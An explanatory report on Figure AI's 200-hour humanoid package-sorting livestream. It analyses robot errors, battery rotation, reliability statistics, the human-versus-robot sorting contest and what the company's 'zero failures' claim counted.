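Zhang and colleagues also note that a policy trained by imitation, as Helix is, may perform badly, or fail to recover, in situations unlike its training data. For a parcel robot, this could be a torn bag, two mailers stuck together, or a heap in the chute that no demonstrator faced.

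### What is known about the May 2026 policy

Figure ran its 2025 package tests on the Figure 02 with the first version of Helix. It does not seem to have published a comparable report on the policy that sorted packages in May 2026. The examples in the Helix 02 announcement are a kitchen, a bottle cap, a pill box, a syringe and a box of metal parts.

The simplest guess, based on Figure's other work, is that it made the new policy by training Helix 02 on package demonstrations. *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* says that the network from the package task learned to fold towels with no change except new training data. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* makes the same claim for dishes, and *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* makes it for the newer system. Figure would have needed at least some new package demonstrations, because recordings from the Figure 02 contain no palm-camera images or fingertip readings.

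The 2025 numbers are therefore a guide to the kinds of errors the May robots made, but not to how often they made them. The newer robot has better cameras and hands, which should reduce errors, but it was also working faster than either model in the June tests, which may have led to more of them.

The only accuracy figure for the newer policy comes from Adcock, who told Bloomberg during the run that the goal was 90% success when packages flip for barcode scanning. That is lower than the earlier 94.4%, and a company doesn't usually set a target below what it has already achieved. Adcock may have meant only the packages that needed turning. If half the packages arrived label down and the robots placed all of those correctly, 90% success on the other half would give 95% overall. Otherwise, the robots in San Jose may have been less accurate than the model in the June tests, perhaps because of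 the higher speed.

### How each step goes wrong

Each part of the cycle has its own typical errors, and most of them are visible from outside.

| Step | What goes wrong | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Several packages seem equally suitable | The arms waver between them |
| Reaching | The policy misjudges the distance | The fingers close on air, perhaps several times |
| Gripping | A bag slips, or the fingers miss a mailer's edge | The package drops or stays in the chute |
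| Finding the label | The label is on a hidden face | Extra turns, or a pause |
| Turning | A box tips the wrong way, or a bag folds over | The label faces up or sideways on the belt |
| Flattening | A wrinkle still crosses the barcode | Nothing, because the label is underneath |
| Setting down | The hand pushes too hard or lets go too late | The package slides or flies off the belt |

Pain saw several of these on the stream. The robot often reached for a package as if it were an inch closer than it was, and when the pile looked unusual, it hesitated until something moved or a reset began. Stereo vision and memory were meant to fix poor depth perception and aimless hesitation in 2025, but both problems had evidently persisted.

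Errors are harder to fix after the robot lets go of a package. A missed grasp delays the robot by a second or two, and it can try again because the package is still in the chute, but a package on the belt is soon out of reach. A clumsy-looking robot can therefore be more accurate than a smooth one that sends boxes to the scanner on their sides. According to Messerschmidt, members of the robotics club noticed boxes on their sides, and Humanoid Guide reports that Howard saw a package get knocked off the conveyor.

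Viewers probably missed some errors. They could see when a label faced up or sideways, but when it faced down, only the scanner could detect whether a fold in the plastic had made it unreadable.

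## How the line kept moving through low batteries and faults

Figure AI kept one robot at the belt at a time and swapped it for another when its battery ran low, so several robots shared the 24 hours, and later the 200. The 10,000 packages that a viewer credited to one robot, Frank, around the end of the first day would have taken about eight hours at the run's usual pace, which is the share each robot would have if three split the day equally.

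### Battery life and charging

The Figure 03's battery stores 2.3 kilowatt-hours and lasts five hours at peak performance, according to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*. Adcock told Bloomberg that the working cycle is four hours. The two numbers are consistent if a robot leaves the belt with about a fifth of its charge left. It needs some charge to walk to the charger, because staff would have to carry it away if its battery ran out at the belt.

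The charging pad supplies two kilowatts, so filling an empty 2.3 kWh battery takes 2.3 ÷ 2 = 1.15 hours, or 69 minutes, ignoring losses. Charging from a fifth full takes 55 minutes. That agrees with the "about an hour" for a full recharge in RoboHorizon's *Figure's Humanoid Robots Now Work 24/7, Never Calling in Sick* (2026).

A robot can also upload its sensor recordings while it charges. Figure says the Figure 03's wireless link carries 10 gigabits a second, which is about 4.5 terabytes an hour. This makes the charging time useful to the company, which calls training data one of its bottlenecks.

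In notes that Messerschmidt forwarded, Timm, the hobby roboticist, instead reported that a different robot took over every hour on the first afternoon. He suggested that either the battery lasted only an hour under this workload or the robots needed to cool down. The battery explanation is unlikely, because draining 2.3 kilowatt-hours in an hour would take 2,300 watts, five times the 460 watts implied by Figure's five-hour rating.

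Cooling is a more plausible explanation. Lifting a one-kilogram package half a metre every three seconds takes less than two watts, so nearly all of those 460 watts end up as heat inside a machine with textile covers. The company may also have been cautious at first. Timm wrote his note about four hours into the run, and Adcock described the four-hour cycle two days later, so the robots may have worked longer turns once the first day went well.

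### One handover, step by step

Figure had three months of practice at swapping robots before the May run. In February 2026, Adcock announced that Figure 03 robots were operating day and night at the company's headquarters and managing their own charging. The Rundown Robotics' *Figure's 24/7 humanoid staff* counted seven robots in the videos and noted that the company hadn't disclosed what they were doing all night.

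When the working robot's battery runs low, it signals for a replacement. This signal has to travel between machines, although the robots need no outside connection to handle packages. A charged robot then steps off its pad and walks to the belt, and the robot it is replacing leaves the belt and steps onto the free pad. Because the charged robot moves first, three robots need only two pads.

Once the new robot is standing at the right distance from the chute, it can start on whatever packages are there. It doesn't need any information about what the previous robot did, because each package is a separate job. Handovers would be harder if robots left tasks half finished. If a robot went to charge while packing eight different items into a box, its replacement would have to detect which ones were already inside.

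If each robot worked for three and a half hours, the run included about 57 handovers. Four-hour turns would make it about 50, and hourly turns, as Timm saw, about 200. The line loses output only between one robot's last package and the next robot's first. If that gap is 20 seconds, 57 handovers would stop the line for 19 minutes in total, or 0.16% of the run. Frequent handovers are therefore consistent with Adcock's description of the first 50 hours as having "almost no downtime".

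The handovers tested the robots' walking more than the sorting did, because a robot at the belt barely moves its feet. Each handover required two short walks, one to the belt and one away from it, for a total of more than 100 over the run. The robots made these walks close to each other and to the equipment.

Marco Walther, another member of the robotics club, questioned whether this job needs legs. In the same thread, he proposed fixing robot upper bodies without batteries on both sides of the belt, which would eliminate handovers for charging. But a machine bolted to the floor can't walk away when it breaks down, so somebody has to repair it in place or unbolt it.

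### How many robots a station needs

Suppose a robot can work for W hours on one charge and needs C hours to recharge. Each robot then spends W of every W + C hours at the belt, so a site needs (W + C) ÷ W robots, rounded up to a whole number, to keep a robot at one station without a break.

If a robot works for four hours and charges for 1.15, continuous operation requires 5.15 ÷ 4 = 1.29 robots, so two are enough. The third robot in San Jose was a spare. When three robots take turns of three and a half hours, each has seven hours off between turns and needs little more than one hour to charge. Timm concluded that continuous operation takes three robots, but that would be true only if a robot needed more time to charge and cool than it spent working.

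When several stations share robots, the site multiplies by the number of stations before rounding up. The table shows the result for four cases. The rest period in the third row and the five-minute battery change in the fourth are illustrative assumptions.

| Work and break | Robots per station before rounding | 1 station | 5 stations | 10 stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours' work, 1.15 hours' charging | 1.29 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
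| 3.5 hours' work, 1.15 hours' charging | 1.33 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 hour's work, 1.5 hours' cooling and charging | 2.5 | 3 | 13 | 25 |
| 4 hours' work, 5 minutes' battery change | 1.02 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

Ten separate cells with two robots each would need 20 robots, while ten stations sharing a pool would need 13. The livestream showed a single station, which is the least efficient case because rounding up to a whole number of robots wastes the most there. If robots need long rests to cool down, however, the shared pool for ten stations would need nearly twice as many.

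The last row reflects another approach, battery swapping. The Chinese company UBTech built its Walker S2 humanoid to change its own battery pack, according to Fox News. A quick change brings C close to zero, so the fleet needs fewer robots but more batteries. Swapping doesn't help at a single station that can't tolerate any gap, because somebody still has to cover those five minutes.

The rotation also limited how much work each robot did. With equal shares, three robots would have worked about 67 hours each, in 19 turns of three and a half hours, and five would have worked 40 hours each. A part that wears out after 100 hours at the belt therefore wouldn't have failed during the run unless the robot had already worked many hours before it started.

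### From a small correction to a replacement robot

A low battery is the easiest problem to handle because the robot can measure its charge and request help early. Other problems occur without warning, and Figure AI has several ways to respond to them.

The smallest is a mid-movement correction. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes this in a car factory, where parts shift or rotate in their containers and Helix 02 adjusts the robot's movements as it reaches for them. At the conveyor, such a correction doesn't interrupt the flow of packages, and viewers may not notice that anything went wrong.

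When corrections aren't enough, the robot resets. Glitchwire quotes Adcock as saying that Helix triggers this if the robot gets stuck or the policy "goes out of distribution", meaning it faces a situation unlike those in its training. A timer could detect a stuck robot by checking how long it has gone without placing a package. Recognising an unfamiliar situation is harder, because a neural network will produce some movement in response to any image, however strange.

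A reset changes the robot's posture but doesn't move the packages. The new posture often helps because the cameras get a different view and the arms approach from a different position. But if a box is wedged in the chute, the robot may get stuck on it again. The belt keeps turning during a reset, with no new packages on it for several seconds. Whether that pause counts as a failure depends on the definition of failure.

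The most drastic response to a fault is to withdraw the robot. According to RoboHorizon, a robot at headquarters that detects a hardware or software fault walks to a "triage area", and a replacement comes from elsewhere in the building. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run* reports that Figure described the same arrangement for the livestream. Because the fault comes without warning, the line loses at least the time the replacement takes to reach the belt.

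A faulty robot can make way for its replacement only if it can detect the fault and still walk. It can do both when a wrist motor overheats, because a temperature sensor can detect the heat and the legs still work. A camera knocked slightly out of line might not trigger an alarm, and the robot would keep working but miss more grasps. A robot with a failed hip or computer can't leave. It blocks the spot where its replacement needs to stand, and people have to move the 60-kilogram robot before work can resume.

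It is unclear whether any robot left the line for maintenance during the run. Rose replaced Frank on the second day, possibly because Frank needed maintenance or because the company wanted to show more of its robots. heise online reports 200 hours without a hardware problem, so if Frank did need maintenance, it was probably for a software problem or as a precaution.

People still had some work to do around the cell, such as attaching the name tags. Timm saw a package fall off the side of the conveyor on the first afternoon, and heise online mentions a robot dropping one on the floor. Somebody presumably picked up the fallen packages at intervals. A robot that takes itself to the triage area also needs a technician when it gets there.

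### Robot uptime and line uptime

Availability is the share of time in which a machine is fit to work. Suppose each of three robots is out of order 10% of the time and their faults are independent, meaning a fault in one doesn't make a fault in another more likely. All three are out of order together only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, so at least one is available 99.9% of the time. Over 200 hours, a station would lose an average of 20 hours to faults with one such robot, two hours with two, and 12 minutes with three.

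This slightly overstates the three-robot team's availability, because the last working robot also has to charge. With four hours of work followed by 1.15 hours of charging, one robot can cover the belt only 78% of the time. Exactly one of the three is in working order 2.7% of the time, and counting the charging breaks in those periods lowers the line's availability to about 99.3%. The expected loss over 200 hours rises from 12 minutes to nearly an hour and a half, still far less than 20 hours.

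A line can thus run almost without interruption while its robots break down often. The package counter in San Jose recorded the line's output, so it would have looked much the same whether the robots on the chargers were all working perfectly or one of them had spent a day in the workshop. Humanoid Guide argues that isolating faults and keeping packages moving often matter more to operators than a perfect individual cycle. That is true for deliveries, but whoever maintains the fleet still has to repair every broken robot, including those whose absence didn't affect output.

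The calculation fails when one fault stops all the robots. All of them used Helix 02, so replacing Bob with Frank would probably not have helped with a package that Bob could not sort. A bad software update or a power cut could disable the whole team at once. A jammed belt stops the line even if every robot is working.

Even rare shared faults can cause more downtime than individual ones. In the simpler calculation, which ignores charging breaks, shared faults that stop the whole line 1% of the time reduce its availability from 99.9% to 98.9%. A fourth robot would raise that by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

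A site can reduce the risk from updates by installing each one on a single robot and letting that robot work a few turns before updating the others. The rotation makes this easy because two robots are always off the belt and can keep the old version. To handle a jam, the site needs either a person who can clear the belt or a second belt.

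## How fast the robots worked compared with people

Scott Walter's challenge required the robots to work an unaided eight-hour shift at human speed, which Adcock put at about three seconds per package, or 1,200 an hour. Around the 24-hour mark, he said the Figure 03 was approaching that pace, according to Humanoid Guide.

### The three-second benchmark

Noqta (2026) and The Machine Herald also give three seconds as the human average. The Machine Herald took the figure from a reprint of Bloomberg's interview with Adcock. The figure may well be right, but neither report adds a second measurement.

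The US Postal Service's target of one package every four seconds at each feeding station, or 900 an hour, is a rough outside comparison. This target applies to the whole machine, so the people feeding it may be able to work faster. The crews described earlier who sort parcels entirely by hand handle roughly 100 to 180 an hour per person, but they also read each address and choose the destination. A "human rate" for parcels can therefore vary about tenfold depending on how much of the job it covers.

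Figure's earlier claim of beating human demonstrators is also weak evidence of how fast the robots are compared with people. The demonstrators in Figure's February 2025 tests were teleoperating a robot. People probably work more slowly that way than with their own hands, so a policy could beat its demonstrators and still be slower than an ordinary worker.

It is also unclear whether Adcock's three-second benchmark includes breaks. Someone who places a package every three seconds but takes 50 minutes of breaks in a ten-hour day averages 3.27 seconds per package over the whole day. That 9% difference is larger than any gap between the robots and the benchmark during the run.

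### The robots' pace over 200 hours

Over the run, the robots averaged 1,248 packages an hour, or one every 2.89 seconds. That is about 4% faster than Adcock's benchmark, even with every pause included.

The three most exact totals confirm that the pace was steady. The robots averaged 2.82 seconds per package up to hour 26, 2.90 from then to hour 81, and 2.89 from then until the end. The slightly faster start may not be real, because the first count was reported only as "at about 26 hours". If it came half an hour later, the first average would be 2.88 seconds.

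Rounded totals give much stranger results over short periods. The 28,000 packages announced at 24 hours and the 38,000 that Jungco reports at 30 hours would mean one package every 2.2 seconds in between. The 28,000 count was probably out of date, as explained earlier.

An error of 1,000 in the package count changes the calculated rate by about 13% over six hours but only 0.4% over 200 hours, so the average for the whole run is the best single measure of the robots' speed.

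Particle.news' *Figure AI Says F.03 Humanoids Completed 200‑Hour Sorting Run* gives a range of roughly 2.6 to 2.83 seconds per package. The robots can't have averaged 2.6 seconds for the whole run, because they would have handled about 277,000 packages, more than they did. To work at 2.6 seconds between pauses, they would have had to pause for a tenth of the time, or 20 hours. Adcock told Bloomberg there was "almost no downtime", so 2.6 seconds was more likely their speed over a fast stretch.

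### The contest with Aimé Gérard

On 17 May, four days into the run, Adcock posted on X, "We got bored. Time for Man vs. Machine". Aimé Gérard, an intern at the company, then spent ten hours doing the same job as the robots in front of a live audience.

Adcock posted the scores on 18 May. Gérard handled 12,924 packages and the robots 12,732, so he won by 192, or 1.5%. According to ForkLog's *Figure AI’s Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026), many people who bet on the result expected the robots to win.

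In the contest, one person competed against robots that took turns. ForkLog describes one robot replacing another after about an hour, and another change more than three hours later. Only one robot worked at a time, so the contest compared one human workstation with one robot workstation.

The published averages were 2.79 seconds per package for Gérard and 2.83 for the robots. Each average equals ten hours (36,000 seconds) divided by the number of packages each side sorted, so both count every pause as working time, including Gérard's lunch break.

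#### How fast he worked between breaks

BeInCrypto's *Human Intern Beats Figure AI’s Humanoid Robot in 10-Hour Contest* reports that Gérard received meal and rest breaks under California labour law, but doesn't give their length. Smith (2026), a California employment lawyer, explains that most employees are entitled to at least a 30-minute meal break after working more than five hours, and a paid ten-minute rest for every four hours worked or major fraction of that. For shifts of more than six and up to ten hours, rest breaks total 20 minutes, according to the state Supreme Court ruling quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024).

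The legal minimum was therefore 50 minutes of breaks. If Gérard took exactly that, he handled his 12,924 packages in nine hours and ten minutes of work, at 2.55 seconds each. With a full hour off, his working pace would have been 2.51 seconds per package. At 2.55 seconds, he was placing about 1,410 packages an hour, 11% more than the robots' average of 1,273, but he lost most of that lead during his breaks.

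The reported course of the contest fits this estimate. ProPakistani's *Human Intern Beats Humanoid Robot at Its Own Game* (2026) reports that the robots moved ahead around the fifth hour, after Gérard took a bathroom break, and that he later regained the lead. A bathroom break alone probably wouldn't have put the robots ahead. At a steady 1,410 packages an hour, with one ten-minute rest, he would have led by about 450 after five hours, and the robots would have gained only 106 during a five-minute absence. They would have gained 637 during a half-hour lunch, enough to overtake him. If he had taken lunch by then, the bathroom break may just have been when the counter showed the robots in front.

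ForkLog reports that he tired and slowed down, as people had expected. If he took 50 minutes off, he must have spent less than 2.55 seconds per package early on, and he would have lost the contest with about eight more minutes of breaks.

#### What the contest cost him

Adcock wrote that Gérard "said his left forearm is basically broken", followed by a laughing emoji. This was a joke about soreness. ForkLog describes a sore left forearm and calloused hands, and BeInCrypto also mentions blisters on Gérard's fingers. If the packages weighed half a kilogram on average, he lifted about six and a half tonnes in one shift.

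His condition afterwards makes it doubtful that he could have repeated the result every day. He was also working for an audience, in a contest he knew would last one shift, so his pace was probably faster than a warehouse can expect from its staff every day. If he had worked 10% more slowly, he would have averaged 1,163 packages an hour including breaks, and the robots' average for the whole run would have been 7% higher than his.

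The robots made no comparable extra effort. They were 2% faster in the contest than over the full 200 hours, possibly because of an easier mix of packages or fewer resets. That difference is larger than the winning margin, which Noqta calls small enough to be "inside the noise of any given shift". This seems right for the final scores, but Gérard's lead in working pace was much larger, and slightly better luck for the robots wouldn't have removed it.

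### Which speed matters to a warehouse

Discussions of the run use three measures of speed. Peak pace is the speed over a short, fast stretch, working pace leaves out breaks and stoppages, and the whole-shift average divides the total time by the number of packages. The table compares the main figures and shows whether each includes pauses.

| Who or what | Seconds per package | Packages an hour | Pauses included |
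|---|---|---|---|
| Adcock's benchmark for people | about 3 | about 1,200 | Not stated |
| Robots, 200 hours | 2.89 | 1,248 | Yes |
| Robots, contest | 2.83 | 1,273 | Yes |
| Gérard, contest | 2.79 | 1,292 | Yes |
| Gérard, assuming 50 minutes of breaks | 2.55 | 1,410 | No |

For most planning, a warehouse needs the average rate over a whole shift, including time lost to lunch breaks and resets. Both delay parcels, and the manager has to know how many will be sorted before a truck leaves.

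However, many sites wouldn't leave a feeding station empty at lunchtime. If a relief worker as fast as Gérard had covered his 50 minutes of breaks, the human station would have handled about 14,100 packages in ten hours, nearly 1,400 more than the robots. The robots already had relief in the contest, since a charged one took over whenever the working one had to stop. Adding a relief worker would, however, require more hours of paid work.

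Peak pace matters when parcels arrive in bursts. Suppose a truck delivers 500 parcels to a station over 20 minutes. At the robots' contest average, 76 parcels would still be waiting at the end, compared with 30 at Gérard's estimated working pace. A person can also speed up for a few minutes when the pile grows and rest afterwards. A robot will clear the same pile at its usual speed unless its software has a faster setting that it can use safely.

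The machine downstream also limits how much speed is useful. Both Gérard and the robots would have been fast enough to meet the Postal Service's target of one package every four seconds per station. A site with that target would gain nothing from handling each package another tenth of a second faster, and would do better to reduce the number placed on the belt the wrong way up.

### Counting only readable packages

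A fairer comparison would count only the packages that a scanner could read. The contest totals may already do this, if the counter was connected to the barcode reader under the belt and left out packages with the label on the wrong side. If the counter registered every package that passed, both totals are too high by an unknown amount.

The Machine Herald notes that Figure AI didn't disclose how many packages the robots misplaced. It also cites a 0.3% "breakage rate" from BigGo Finance, which would be about four packages an hour, but that rate covers damage rather than label direction. For barcodes, the available figures are the 90% goal Adcock gave Bloomberg and the 94.4% an older robot achieved in 2025. Gérard's accuracy is also unknown.

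The table applies several possible success rates to the contest, assuming the counter included every package. The last column assumes a worker needs 30 seconds to fetch an unreadable package and scan it by hand, an invented but reasonable figure. The seconds include pauses.

| Station and assumed barcode success rate | Readable packages an hour | Seconds per readable package | Unreadable packages an hour | Minutes of repair work per hour |
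|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 90% | 1,146 | 3.14 | 127 | 64 |
| Robots, 94.4% | 1,202 | 3.00 | 71 | 36 |
| Robots, 99% | 1,260 | 2.86 | 13 | 6 |
| Gérard, 99% | 1,279 | 2.81 | 13 | 6 |

If the robots had placed 94.4% of packages correctly, they would have averaged three seconds per readable package, which was Adcock's benchmark. If Gérard had placed 99% correctly and the robots 94.4%, his margin would have grown from 192 packages to about 776. The robots would have won on this measure if they had placed 99% correctly and Gérard less than 97.5%.

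The repair work matters more than these changes in the score. At 90% success, every robot station would need more than one full-time person to deal with the labels it got wrong, who could have been placing packages instead. A site can avoid most of this work by sending unreadable packages round again, as the loop in San Jose did automatically. Some would need a third or fourth attempt, but this would add only a fraction of a second per package on average. The usefulness of a speed of 2.83 seconds per package therefore depends heavily on how the site handles its rejects.

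### Whether a person can win again

After the contest, Adcock wrote, "This is the last time a human will ever win". He had some reason for confidence, since the robots took 30% less time per package than Figure's best laboratory time of 4.05 seconds, set less than a year earlier in June 2025. They needed to sort only 1.5% more packages to match Gérard's total. At 2.6 seconds per package, which Particle.news gives as the fast end of the range, they would have sorted about 13,850 packages in ten hours and won by more than 900.

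The length of the contest matters as much as the robots' speed. ForkLog reports that the robots kept sorting after Gérard had finished, so at their contest pace they would have passed his total about nine minutes later. No single person could beat them over 24 hours, because people have to sleep. But in a one-hour race, Gérard would be fresh and wouldn't need a lunch break. The robots would have to cut their time per package by about 10% to beat his estimated average working pace, and he was probably faster than his average in the first hour.

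A 10% cut seems achievable for this job, though faster movements also make a robot drop or misplace more packages. The prediction is much less likely to hold if the conditions change. Francisco Cruz Naranjo, a robotics lecturer at the University of New South Wales, considers robots much better at repetitive tasks without constant pauses, but says they still struggle to adapt quickly in fast-changing settings, according to LeoDex's *Figure's humanoid robots impress in demos, but years from replacing workers*. A person would have a good chance of beating even a robot that was faster at the San Jose belt if the contest included torn bags, unfamiliar packaging and a chute that sometimes jammed.

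## What "zero failures" counted and how much reliability it shows

Scott Walter had asked for eight hours without human intervention, and before the run RoboHorizon said such a shift would separate an expensive demonstration from a usable workforce. Adcock's post at the 24-hour mark, which Glitchwire reproduced, instead reported "zero failures". He didn't define a failure in that post, and the word's meaning changed over the following week.

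### What the company counted as a failure

At first, a failure seems to have meant anything that stopped the work. At 30 hours, Figure claimed "no downtime", according to Jungco. At about 50 hours, Adcock softened this to "almost no downtime" in an interview with Bloomberg and said nobody had intervened. According to OODA Loop, by 72 hours the run was to end when a robot physically broke down. Coverage of the finished run was mostly about hardware. heise online wrote of 200 hours without a hardware problem, and the report excerpted by Human Progress said the robots had not had "a single hardware failure".

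The final wording was stricter than the original in one way, because it covered any hardware failure, even if a spare robot took over and the work hardly stopped. But it was looser in another, because it left out stops caused by the policy, such as a robot spending five minutes stuck on a wedged box. The looser part matters more here because nearly all the trouble that viewers described came from the policy.

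The table applies each meaning to the events that can occur at the belt. An intervention is any human action needed to keep the robot or the line working.

| Event | Hardware failure? | Intervention? | Stop in the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label faces up or sideways | No | No, since the loop brings the package back | No |
| Package falls on the floor | No | Only if the line needs it back | No |
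| Automatic reset | No | No | For several seconds |
| Robot swap for charging | No | No | For several seconds |
| Robot swap after a fault | Yes, if a part broke | Not at the belt, though someone must repair the robot | Until the replacement arrives |
| A person clears a jammed belt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robot collapses at the belt | Yes, if a part broke | Yes | Yes |

The claim about hardware covers only broken robots, so it would still be true if the robots had put labels the wrong way up or an engineer had restarted the software. Adcock's separate claim of no intervention rules out such restarts, at least for the first 50 hours. To check that claim, an outsider would need a log of every time someone entered the cell, touched a robot or changed its software, and why.

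### Errors visible on the stream

The robots did make mistakes. The TechRadar reporter, who watched part of the first shift, saw them place everything correctly "bar a couple of exceptions". heise online mentions one package dropped and another badly placed. AI Brief's *Figure AI turns a package-sorting robot into a 24-hour livestream test* (2026), a summary of Business Insider's reporting, mentions pauses and occasional errors. Alan Timm had a worse impression, at least of the boxes.

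These accounts are not enough to calculate an error rate. Someone who watches for ten minutes sees about 208 packages, of which about two would be misplaced at a 1% error rate and about ten at 5%. Most casual viewers would miss some of those errors.

No misplacement rate has been published, so 5% is used here only as an illustration. It is close to the older robot's 5.6% in the 2025 tests. At that rate, the robots would have misplaced about 12,500 packages, or roughly one a minute for eight days, and "zero failures" could still be true under any of the meanings above.

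If the reader under the belt was working, Figure could settle the matter by publishing its log. An outsider could also get a decent estimate from a recording. To measure a rate of around 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, they would need to check about 1,800 packages (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01²), or an hour and a half of video. They should use short clips from random moments across the 200 hours, because the same awkward bag could come round the loop repeatedly and might skew the result from a single 90-minute stretch.

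### Ayanna Howard's assessment

Humanoid Guide reports that Howard, the Ohio State roboticist, said in the first two days that the run was impressive because it appeared to have gone so long without a failure. But she thought the robots still looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for real logistics work.

One reason was that she had seen labels facing the wrong way, as well as the package knocked off the conveyor. Another was that a logistics centre needs machines that can recognise and handle a wider range of things and deal with exceptions. According to AI Brief, she thought the robots were still far from being fully autonomous workers there.

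The run continued for about 170 hours after she spoke. The extra hours were more evidence of endurance, which strengthened the favourable part of her verdict. They didn't address her objections, because the task stayed just as narrow and Figure released no accuracy data that might have answered her objection about the labels.

Figure doesn't appear to have replied to her. Adcock came closest by setting a 90% goal for flipping packages, a concession that the labels still needed work. "Science project" undersells hardware that ran for eight days, but it seems a fair description of the job, because the belt led back to the chute and a wrong label had no consequences.

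### What 200 hours without a failure can show

Even if Figure's hardware claim is exactly right and there were no failures in 200 hours, the robots' average time between failures could be much longer than 200 hours, or shorter, if they were lucky.

The standard calculation uses the mean time between failures, M. If a failure is equally likely in every hour, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−T/M). If M were 20 hours, the chance of a 200-hour run without a failure would be about 1 in 22,000, so 20 hours is implausible. If M were 100 hours, the chance would be 14%, so 100 hours is quite possible.

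Statisticians usually reject any value of M that would give the observed result less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−T/M) equal to 0.05 gives T/M = 3.0, so the lowest value not rejected is about T/3. The table shows this lower bound for various failure-free runs. Its last column gives the chance of at least one failure in an eight-hour shift if M equals the bound.

| Hours without a failure | Lower bound on mean time between failures | Chance of a failure in one shift at that bound |
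|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.7 hours | 95% |
| 24 | 8 hours | 63% |
| 72 | 24 hours | 28% |
| 200 | 67 hours | 11% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 hours | 0.8% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 hours | 0.4% |

Completing the planned eight-hour shift without a failure would have shown very little about reliability, because robots that failed every 2.7 hours on average would still get through such a shift one time in 20. The best argument for extending the run to 200 hours is that it raised the lower bound on the average time between failures 25-fold.

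Still, 67 hours is modest for a warehouse. At that rate, a site with ten such stations running day and night would have between three and four failures a day. The true mean could easily be several times higher, since a mean of 289 hours would give a 200-hour run without a failure half the time, but a buyer can't rely on that without more evidence. To show a mean of 1,000 hours, Figure would need about 3,000 hours without a failure, or 125 days at one belt.

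#### If one stop counted

The bound also assumes that there were no failures. The Polymarket prices suggest one two-minute stop, at about hour 109. With one failure, the calculation must include the chance of exactly one as well as the chance of none, so the equation becomes e^(−T/M) × (1 + T/M) = 0.05. This gives T/M = 4.74, and the bound drops from 67 hours to 42.

That figure is for two-minute stops, whereas the 67 hours is for broken hardware, so both could be right. A buyer would want the two numbers separately, because a robot that recovers from a stop by itself sorts a few dozen fewer packages, while a broken one needs a repair.

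Figure's reason for stopping when it did might matter too. The calculation still works if the company picked 200 hours because it is a round number. If staff had noticed a joint running hot and stopped before it failed, the bound would overstate the robots' reliability. Nothing in the coverage suggests this, but setting the finishing time before the start would have ruled it out.

### Parts that wear out

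The formula assumes a constant failure rate, meaning that a robot with 5,000 hours of use is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that started work yesterday. This may be roughly true of failures caused by power cuts, but not of failures in gears, cables and soft fingertips, which wear with use.

Engineers often describe wear with a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of a part lasting t hours is e^(−(t/η)^k). Here η sets the typical lifetime, and k sets how strongly the risk of failure depends on age. When k is 1, age doesn't matter and the formula is the same as before. When k is 3, a new part hardly ever fails and an old one fails often.

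A hypothetical part with η = 1,000 hours and k = 3 would last 893 hours on average. If three robots share a 200-hour run, each works for 67 hours, and the chance that the part fails in any of them is less than 1 in 1,000. With a constant failure rate and the same average life, the chance would be 20%. A 200-hour run is therefore very unlikely to reveal this kind of weakness.

Somebody has to run a few robots for a very long time, because using more robots doesn't solve the problem. Thirty robots working 200 hours each would accumulate 6,000 hours, which would appear to show a mean of 2,000. If every robot had the hypothetical part, the fleet would still have a 79% chance of finishing without a failure, and the company would then announce a mean more than twice the true one.

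Earlier use can also lower a robot's failure rate. New machines often have a badly seated connector or a weak solder joint that shows up in the first days, and they fail less once those faults are fixed. If Figure had already used its robots for weeks before the stream, a customer with new ones might see more failures at first.

Software doesn't wear out, but the assumption fails for it too, for a different reason. A policy fails when it encounters something it can't handle, so the number of different situations matters, not the number of hours. If the loop in San Jose held 200 packages (again an invented number), each went round about 1,250 times. A policy that handled all 200 on the first day would probably handle them on the eighth, so the extra week would show little about how it would handle a new package.

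Beijing's city government has set humanoid reliability targets that address some of this. Its plan of 11 November 2026 calls for a mean time between failures of more than 2,000 hours by 2028, according to the *Beijing News* commentary *小螺号｜2000小时无故障写进硬指标，机器人要先“用得住”* (程, 2026). Its separate targets for wear are an annual failure rate below 10% for core moving parts and hands, and a design life of more than five years for the whole robot.

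The targets are reasonably consistent with each other. A robot that works four hours and charges for a little over one can work about 6,800 hours a year. At one failure per 2,000 hours, it would fail three or four times a year. Thirty moving parts, each with a 10% annual failure rate, would produce about three failures a year. The plan also calls for at least five service platforms that can test reliability and safety, among other things. A single station would need about 250 days to demonstrate 2,000 hours without a failure.

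### Measuring output and help together

A better test would measure how much the robot got done and how often it needed help, under one stated set of rules. Tommoro Robotics (2026), in *Habilis-β*, does this for its own vision-language-action model. It reports successful tasks per hour and mean time between interventions, which is the run's length divided by the number of interventions.

The test lasts an hour. The robot repeats the same job without a reset after each success, so small errors can build up. An intervention occurs when the robot runs out of time on a cycle or when the operator aborts, for instance with the emergency stop. The operator then resets the robot and the scene while the clock keeps running. Staff shuffle the bins after five interventions in a row, and refill them if they are less than 10% full and the robot has failed three times in a row.

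In the real-world version, a two-armed humanoid called the RB-Y1 had to take one object with each hand from bins holding more than 100 jumbled objects, then drop both into an open box moving past on a conveyor. Tommoro compared its model with π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, both of which it trained in two ways. The "continuous" data in the table include unstructured play and recordings of a person repeating the job without stopping.

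| Model | Training data | Tasks per hour | Seconds between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habilis-β | Continuous, sped up | 124 | 137.4 | 82.7% |
| π0.5 | Continuous | 79 | 94.6 | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Continuous | 63 | 78.2 | 57.7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Standard | 33 | 53.7 | 33.0% |
| π0.5 | Standard | 19 | 46.1 | 19.6% |

The continuous recordings helped both rival models a lot. Ordinary training examples begin from a tidy arrangement and end at the first success, so they don't train a policy to handle the mess left by its own earlier actions, which matters for any robot that has to work a shift.

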